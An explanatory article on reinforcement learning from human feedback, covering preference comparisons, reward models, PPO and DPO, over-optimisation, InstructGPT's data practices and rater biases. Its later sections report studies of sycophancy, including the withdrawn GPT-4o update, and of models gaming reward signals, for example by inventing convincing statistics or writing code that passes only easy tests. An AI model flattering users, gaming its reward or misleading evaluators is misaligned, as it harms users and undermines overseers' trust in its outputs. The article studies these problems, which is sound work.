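Reinforcement learning needs a score for every reply the model writes. Nobody knows how to write a formula that weighs accuracy against warmth, length and caution in, for example, a reply to a worried parent. People can't score every reply themselves because a model in training writes far more than they could read.

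In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) dealt with both problems while training AI to control simulated robots and play Atari games. A person watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices and scored the rest of the practice, so people had to judge less than 1% of it. With 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do repeated backflips. Demonstrating the movement would have been hard because the robot's body is nothing like a person's.

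The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. A rater may mark more generously in the afternoon than in the morning, but that shouldn't change which of two replies she picks. On the robotics tasks, reward models that learned from comparisons also worked much better than ones that learned from exact scores, but on the Atari games neither kind was consistently better.

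### What the rater sees

A rater usually sees a conversation that ends with two possible replies. She marks which one she prefers, and often by how much. Lambert gives two example scales. On a 5-point scale, 1 means reply A is much better, 3 is a tie, and 5 means reply B is much better. An 8-point scale, which Anthropic used in its early work on Claude, has no middle value, so the rater has to favour one reply.

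Developers often reduce raters' answers to a binary choice before training. If one rater picks response A because response B could kill a child, and another picks A because it has fewer commas, the reward model gets the same record from both.

Raters can also score each reply separately, for instance from 1 to 5. A developer can turn these scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scored reply with a lower-scored one. But Lambert reports that developers commonly train on raters' direct choices between replies and keep the scores as extra information.

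Products also collect comparisons from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows two replies and asks which is better. Lambert reproduces a pair he was shown, which were so similar in content that OpenAI would have learned very little from his choice.

### How choices become scores

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. The developer replaces the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and an answer. The reward model can therefore interpret a question about paracetamol before it is trained on raters' preferences.

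The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects these numbers with raters' choices. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the gap between two players' Elo points predicts how likely one is to beat the other. If the rater chose answer $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$ for prompt x, the loss is

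$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss that classifiers use, with the rater's choice as the label. Suppose the reward model scores the curt, correct reply to the parent at 1.5 and the warm, vague one at 0.5. The difference is 1.0, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers the correct reply. The loss is 0.31 if she does and 1.31 if she doesn't.

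| Score difference | Predicted chance of choosing the higher-scoring reply | Loss if the rater chooses it | Loss if she chooses the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

When two scores differ by 1.0, the loss has a slope of 0.27 if the rater agrees with the model and 0.73 if the rater disagrees. A surprising choice therefore changes the scores 2.7 times as strongly as an expected one, so careless clicks do more harm, especially on easy comparisons. Christiano and colleagues limited this harm by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the loss on any one comparison below about 3.0.

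Over many comparisons, the score difference that minimizes the loss depends on the share of raters who choose each answer. The loss is lowest at a difference of 1.0 if 73 of 100 raters choose the correct answer, and at 4.6 if 99 do. A trivial improvement that everybody notices can therefore produce a larger score difference than a vital warning that a quarter of raters overlook.

Meta tried to keep some information about the strength of preferences. For *Llama 2*, raters marked the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). The loss then included a margin m, which was larger for stronger preferences:

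$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

With a margin of 1, a score difference of 1.0 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, particularly on pairs that differed clearly.

Meta's safety reward model agreed with raters on safety comparisons 94% of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55% of the time when they had marked the difference as negligible. Raters also agreed with each other less on close pairs, so part of the problem was that there was no consistent preference to learn.

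A rater can produce comparisons faster by ranking several answers at once. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons. But these carry much less information than 36 separate judgments. When OpenAI shuffled such pairs together as if they were independent, its reward model overfitted, learning quirks of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. The company fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together.

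### How the reward model trains the main model

The next step needs prompts but no further human judgments. The model writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. A third network, the value function, estimates what score to expect. If the answer beats that estimate, training raises the probability of its tokens, and if the answer falls short, training lowers it. In simplified form, the change in the weights θ is

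$$\Delta\theta\propto\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where R is the reward and b is the expected reward. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far the model can move in one update.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score to stop the model from drifting too far from where it started. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the full reward as

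$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $P_0$ is the starting model, which has already had supervised fine-tuning, and β sets the size of the penalty. Suppose one reply scores 2.0 but has become 20 times as likely as it was under the starting model, while another scores 1.5 and is exactly as likely as before. With β = 0.1, the penalty on the first reply is 0.3, so its final score of 1.7 is still higher than the second reply's 1.5. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 1.5, and the first reply's final score falls to 0.5, below the second's. The average log ratio over the model's own answers is called the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far the model has drifted.

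According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty is meant to discourage the model from giving the same kind of answer every time and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model learned from.

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned to summarize only from the posters' summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the benefit came from length, because the RLHF models wrote longer summaries. After correcting for length, people still preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model to the posters' about 65% of the time.

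This is strong evidence that comparisons can improve on imitation. But it doesn't show whether an hour of comparing summaries is more useful than an hour of writing them, because the Reddit users weren't trying to produce training data, and the researchers couldn't afford to collect an equivalent amount of carefully written summaries.

### Can a developer skip the reward model?

Training with PPO requires running several large models at once and can be unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, that trains the main model directly on the comparisons.

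It relies on a mathematical fact about the penalised reward. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the model that earns the highest average reward has the form

$$P^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,P_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the parent's question had only two possible replies. The starting model gives the correct one 20% of the time and the vague one 80%, and their scores are 1.5 and 0.5. With β = 1, the best model gives the correct reply 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, a weaker penalty than β = 1, it does so 65% of the time.

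The formula also works in reverse. If $P^*$ is the best model for some reward, that reward must be

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so the Z(x) term cancels out. Replacing $P^*$ with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{P_0(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{P_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

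At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely than it was under the starting model and the rejected answer becomes less likely. Both ratios include the starting model's probabilities, so the drift penalty is built into the formula.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) reports results as good as PPO's or better, with almost no tuning. Anyone with a set of comparisons can use DPO without building a reward model or doing reinforcement learning. But in its basic form, DPO trains only on the answers in those comparisons. If the model develops a new fault during training, such as lecturing parents, DPO doesn't score the answers that show it.

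### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model predicts raters' choices imperfectly, and training rewards any answer the reward model overrates. Too much training can therefore make answers worse, a problem called over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues found that light training against an early version of their reward model improved summaries. With stronger training, people liked the summaries less and less, until higher scores from the reward model went with lower human approval.

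Measuring the effect precisely would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of human raters. They treated the scores of this "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those comparisons. Finally, they optimised answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

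They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy's score kept rising. The curves fitted two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

R is the improvement in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = a/2b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more answers would lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted their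 later results for up to 60,000.

Suppose the longer answers in the raters' comparisons were generally better. The reward model learns to give length a high score, which works well enough until the main model writes longer answers than any the raters saw. The extra length may then only waste the reader's time, but the score keeps rising. In some of its other experiments, OpenAI saw models produce very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

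Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. The popular drift penalty kept the model closer to its starting point, but at any given distance from that point the gold score was no higher than without the penalty, so stopping training early would have worked equally well. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

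The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, so it also leaves out the error real raters can make when they prefer a reply that only looks right.

Gao and colleagues didn't find a neat rule for how the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

$$\text{improvement}\propto\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

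M is the number of comparisons, and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. If K isn't the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles log M and increases the improvement by only about 41%. The rule implies that a developer with few comparisons should keep the model close to its starting point, and can let the model move further away as the developer collects more.

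The researchers tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It also held when they added random errors to the choices. But a single model made every choice, and human raters disagree with one another in less random ways. If the rule also holds for human raters, a developer that already has a million comparisons will gain little from buying a second million of the same kind.

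### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

OpenAI's InstructGPT is still one of the best-documented uses of RLHF on a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from GPT-3, which had only been pretrained.

The researchers hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Applicants had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and scored the replies from 1 to 7. They also asked applicants for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech. The cut-offs were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and an average of 6 out of 7 for the replies, though the final choice was subjective.

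The screened contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who weren't screened and produced none of the data, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening therefore doesn't explain the high agreement, though its main purpose was to find people who were good with sensitive material. In the earlier work on summaries, OpenAI's own researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

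Each stage of training had its own set of prompts:

| Stage | Prompts | Where they came from | What the contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | About 13,000 | 11,295 from contractors, 1,430 from customers | Demonstrations |
| Reward model | About 33,000 | 6,623 from contractors, 26,584 from customers | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | About 31,000 | All from customers | Nothing |

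The first set is less varied than its size suggests, because the researchers turned some of the contractors' instructions into several training examples each. The second set produced at least 200,000 comparisons, since each ranking contains at least six.

A contractor first rated the quality of each answer separately, from 1 to 7, and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction. She then ranked all the answers, with ties where two seemed about equally good.

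The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even for the largest InstructGPT model, because training a bigger one could be unstable. Reinforcement learning improved the answers but made the model worse at some standard tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage recovered much of the loss. Even with this added text, reinforcement learning on the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

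Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

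Other results were weaker. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. When prompted to produce toxic text, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. It also showed no significant improvement on tests for social bias.

The guidelines may partly explain this obedience. While the contractors were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so the model learned those priorities. When the contractors judged the model in the final tests, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

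Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. The researchers also trained reward models on ratings from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on ratings from the rest. The models predicted the new contractors' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the contractors whose ratings they had learned from. The drop was small, so the models had learned more than the tastes of particular people. But all the contractors came from the same vendors, so the test doesn't measure how well their preferences match those of other groups.

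### Whose preferences did InstructGPT learn?

InstructGPT learned from the contractors, most of whom were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that it learned human values in general. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three-quarters were under 35.

The researchers say they also influenced the model, because they wrote the guidelines and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers influenced it too, by writing most of the later prompts. A customer might want a model that keeps people on its website as long as possible, which those people may not want. For most of the project, customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees, so early customers were disproportionately from the company's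 own networks.

OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of the comparisons, to save money. Contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so a second contractor would have chosen differently in more than a quarter of cases, and the training data doesn't show which ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the average preference may be the wrong target in some cases. They suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when the text mostly affects that group.

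### Why comparisons go out of date

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens if people give all their feedback at the start, before training has changed the model's behaviour. In the video game Pong, some reward models learned only part of what winning requires. The models trained with them learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

In theory, collecting new comparisons on the latest model's answers also reduces over-optimisation. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

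Meta did this on a large scale for *Llama 2*. Its raters wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two versions of the model. They delivered over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, of which Lambert counts 14. Meta used them to train five successive versions of its chat model with RLHF. Before training each new version, Meta collected comparisons on the latest model's answers, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on kinds of answers it hasn't seen.

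For the first four versions, Meta's largest model wrote several answers to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. The team began using proximal policy optimization (PPO) only after that. It also left out any comparison in which a rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

On-policy data is probably a matter of degree rather than a strict requirement. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of answers from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning, and the method still worked. Meta kept older public comparisons in its training mix and saw no harm from them. In their work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues replaced continuous collection with large, less frequent batches as part of an effort to improve raters' judgments.

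The need for fresh comparisons puts pressure on both developers and vendors. In Lambert's example of a fairly small contract, lasting six weeks and worth about $500,000, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed guidelines. The early batches are partly for calibration, and the buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the buyer may have to spend the last weeks paying people to compare answers from a model it no longer trusts.

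Developers can't always wait, because vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, especially for subjects in demand such as coding and maths. Lambert adds that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a finished model. Demonstrations are easier to buy, since they don't have to come from the latest model and can wait until the developer is ready.

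### What is public about current practice

According to Lambert, the largest recent public sets of human comparisons are two 2025 datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. HelpSteer2-Preference adds comparisons to an earlier set of ratings, and HelpSteer3-Preference covers a wider range of tasks and languages. Lambert also reports that, as of 2026, no developer of an open model has released all of the model's human preference data with an account of how it was collected. Outside researchers therefore can't check a whole project, from the guidelines and the raters to the finished model.

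Developers have published less about this work since *Llama 2*. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose about their data and the values they aim for, describes how Meta said it used preference data but finds no comparable information in the follow-up work.

The methods are now also used without human raters. A developer can make comparisons automatically by pairing a right answer to a maths problem with a wrong one. Many new teams use AI feedback or an existing reward model because human comparisons are expensive and hard to organise. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI comparisons is unknown for the newest models.

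## Which of the raters' habits end up in the model?

Raters have habits that no developer asked for, such as a liking for long answers. A habit gets into the finished model in three steps. Raters' choices favour it, the reward model learns to score it highly, and training then makes the main model do it more often. Researchers have measured all three steps for length and for agreement with the user, but not for the other habits in this table:

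| Habit | Do raters' choices favour it? | Does the reward model favour it? | Does training increase it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing at length | Yes, slightly | Yes, strongly | Yes, sometimes more than doubling length |
| Agreeing with the user | Yes, slightly | Sometimes | Some kinds increase and others decrease |
| Sounding sure | Yes, and it hides errors | Not tested | One rough comparison between models |
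| Arguing well for wrong answers | Evaluators accepted many | Not measured separately | Disputed |
| Using certain words | Perhaps, very slightly | Not tested | Probably, but other training could be the cause |

Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and comes from models much weaker than those of 2026, so the effect sizes are mostly of historical interest.

### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked answer length through every step of preference training. They trained reward models and then 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. In the first, WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In the second, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In the third, a language model wrote both good replies and deliberately poor ones, so no person chose between them.

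The raters in WebGPT had a small bias towards length, preferring the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But when the reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. During reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

The researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training to find out how much of the higher reward came from length alone. On WebGPT, only 2% of the improvement remained, though that figure is uncertain because few of the original answers were as long as the new ones. With a stronger drift penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, 15% remained. On Stack Exchange, more than half remained, so the effect varies a lot with the subject.

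They also tried dropping the reward model altogether and rewarding the model only for getting close to a target length L:

$$R(y)=1-\left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

On WebGPT, language models acting as judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the real reward model was used. The judges may favour long answers too, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text, which won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

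Why a 55.7% tendency came to dominate the reward is less obvious. The researchers tracked the reward model's predictions during training and found that most stayed close to 50/50. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. This makes sense because length is easy to detect, while judging an answer about children's paracetamol takes some medical knowledge.

No remedy for length bias worked on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues removed comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on Stack Exchange, where answers became shorter than the starting model's and the judges preferred them to those from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding comparisons between an answer to the prompt and an answer to a different prompt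 cut WebGPT answers to 139 tokens with almost no loss of quality, but it made answers on the third dataset longer and worse.

### Agreement with the user

Researchers call a model's agreement sycophancy only when the facts don't justify it, for example when the model agrees with a parent that antibiotics will cure her child's cold. If the parent writes that children need smaller doses than adults, the model should agree.

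*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports sycophancy in all five assistants tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the data Anthropic used to train for helpfulness. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then estimated how much each feature mattered:

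$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\,\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight. This formula predicted raters' choices with 71.3% accuracy, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. No single feature changed the chance of a reply being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful replies.

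For the second step, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgments. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time. The test was tough because each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

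Crowd workers also usually preferred the correction with an explanation, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. They didn't hold these misconceptions themselves and weren't allowed to look anything up, so those who preferred the wrong answer were probably misled by it rather than pleased that it agreed with them. More raters of the same kind might not help much with that, but raters who know the subject could.

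The results for the third step were mixed. As reinforcement learning went on, Claude 2 became more likely to praise arguments that the user liked and to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated such mistakes less often. Sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning started, so pretraining or demonstrations must have contributed.

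Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at human comparisons again, with more attention to whether agreement was justified. An AI grader, which matched the majority of human labels on 92% of a test sample, scored how strongly each reply agreed with the user. The table leaves out ties:

| Dataset | Who chose | Share of choices that went to the more agreeable reply |
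|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Crowd workers, as if they had written the request | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website that compares models | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 52% |

Much of this preference was reasonable. When users made valid factual claims, all three groups favoured the more agreeable reply. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement, the crowd workers slightly favoured it, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement. The researchers, then at Meta, conclude that human preference data doesn't teach models to flatter users indiscriminately. But they didn't train models on these comparisons, and a reward model trained on cases where agreement won for good reasons might still learn to reward agreement in general.

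They also tested 14 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on messages designed to invite unjustified agreement. The rate at which models gave in ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so some developers have evidently found ways to prevent most of this behaviour, at least on this test. Adding a short profile of the user just before the message raised the average rate by 7 percentage points, an increase caused by the prompt rather than by raters.

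### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

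The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the honest reply 0.2 and the flattering one 0.9. If the user ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the honest reply wins by 1.04 to 0.78. Once their weight passes about 0.57, the flattering reply wins, even though the scores from each signal are unchanged.

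OpenAI calls this an early assessment and gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may well give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan and regret it a month later, when the plan has failed.

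Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it. The other test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

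That trial couldn't independently check the reward, because both relied on users' immediate reactions. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. The testers' vague unease was better evidence because it came from people judging the model against OpenAI's own principles.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when its metrics were good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and revise its use of feedback so that long-term satisfaction counted heavily. Revising the feedback is probably the hardest of these changes, because evidence about long-term satisfaction takes months to collect, rather than the seconds needed for a thumbs-up.

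### Confident wording

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes from raters. For example, when someone asks about a child's medicine, "You can safely give her another dose now" sounds more authoritative than "I think the gap is usually four hours, but please check the bottle", though the first answer could harm the child.

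In one study, a group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, mostly written by models, while another group marked specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single preference score can hide them.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the workers. They themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. Workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. Cautious answers contained fewer errors than ordinary ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet the workers thought they contained more. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so a repeat with independent fact-checkers would be more convincing.

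The correlation between assertiveness and quality ratings was 0.68. This may be partly because better answers sound more confident, but the errors that raters missed suggest that they also reward confidence for its own sake.

There is only weak evidence that training passes this habit on to models. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. But the models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. The researchers call the finding preliminary, and they didn't train a reward model or compare the same model before and after RLHF.

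### Persuasive wrong answers

If raters can't check an answer properly, training could reward a model for persuading them rather than for being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported that this happened in ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

In one task, a Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a coding model wrote programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that people mostly wrote a few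 simple tests.

| Task | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgments on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three versions, but correctness barely improved. After training, the reading model invented more convincing statistics, and the coding model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests.

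Faulty code may explain much of these results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found bugs that cut off part of the material the models needed, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* A model that isn't given the passage containing the answer can hardly learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to argue. On the programming task, about 35% of the prompts were also cut short.

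The critics repeated only one of the experiment's three versions, the reading task with Chatbot Arena votes. With a newer Llama model and some small fixes, the misleading behaviour disappeared, though Chandna and colleagues report that the model still learned little of use. When they also fixed the main bugs, RLHF appeared to make the answers much more accurate.

Wen and colleagues had checked for problems by rewarding correct answers directly. Correctness improved, which they took as a sign that their training code worked, but the check didn't reveal the missing text. Their figures still show that rushed evaluators accept many wrong answers, but they are no longer good evidence that normal RLHF makes the problem worse. The critics don't dispute the general claim that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people. That incentive is probably strongest when a model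 can't find the right answer and its raters can't tell that its answer is wrong.

### Words such as "delve"

Soon after ChatGPT's release, readers noticed that language models overused certain words, especially "delve" and "intricate". *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested whether raters could be responsible.

Researchers gave two versions of a small Llama model the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts and had them write the rest. One version had only been pretrained, while the other had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The second version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the first, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It also used almost all of its favourite words more often than the original human authors did.

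They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts that were similar in content and length but differed in how many of these words they used. Nearly half failed attention or other quality checks. The rest chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward call this a highly significant preference, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs from a shared set of 30. A second analysis allows for this, but it tests whether 52.4% differs from zero, when it should test against 50%. By that analysis's own figures, the result is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance.

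The experiment also did not test "delve" itself. The researchers had removed it and 20 other words because many readers had turned against them. When one of the two versions in a pair contained "nuanced", people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, which may reflect a similar backlash.

The trained Llama model clearly favours certain words, but it isn't clear that this came from raters. Juzek and Ward argue that preference training is the most plausible cause, and they may be right, but they didn't train a model on their participants' choices, and the model could also have learned these words from demonstrations. Nobody can confirm their explanation without the comparisons that Meta used.

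### Taste, guidelines or training?

If a model ends every answer about a child's health with three sentences about seeing a doctor, the raters may have liked caution. The guidelines may instead have told them to prefer replies that mention a doctor, or training may have turned their slight preference into a rule. These causes have different remedies, although people often blame the raters in all three cases.

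The third cause is easy to underestimate. Suppose people really do prefer the wordier abstract 52.4% of the time, and a reward model learns this exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two versions' scores then differ by

$$\Delta r=\log\frac{0.524}{0.476}\approx 0.096$$

With a drift penalty of size β, the best possible model multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. If the starting model wrote both versions equally often, the result depends heavily on the penalty:

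| Drift penalty β | How often the best model writes the wordier version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 72% |
| 0.04 | 92% |

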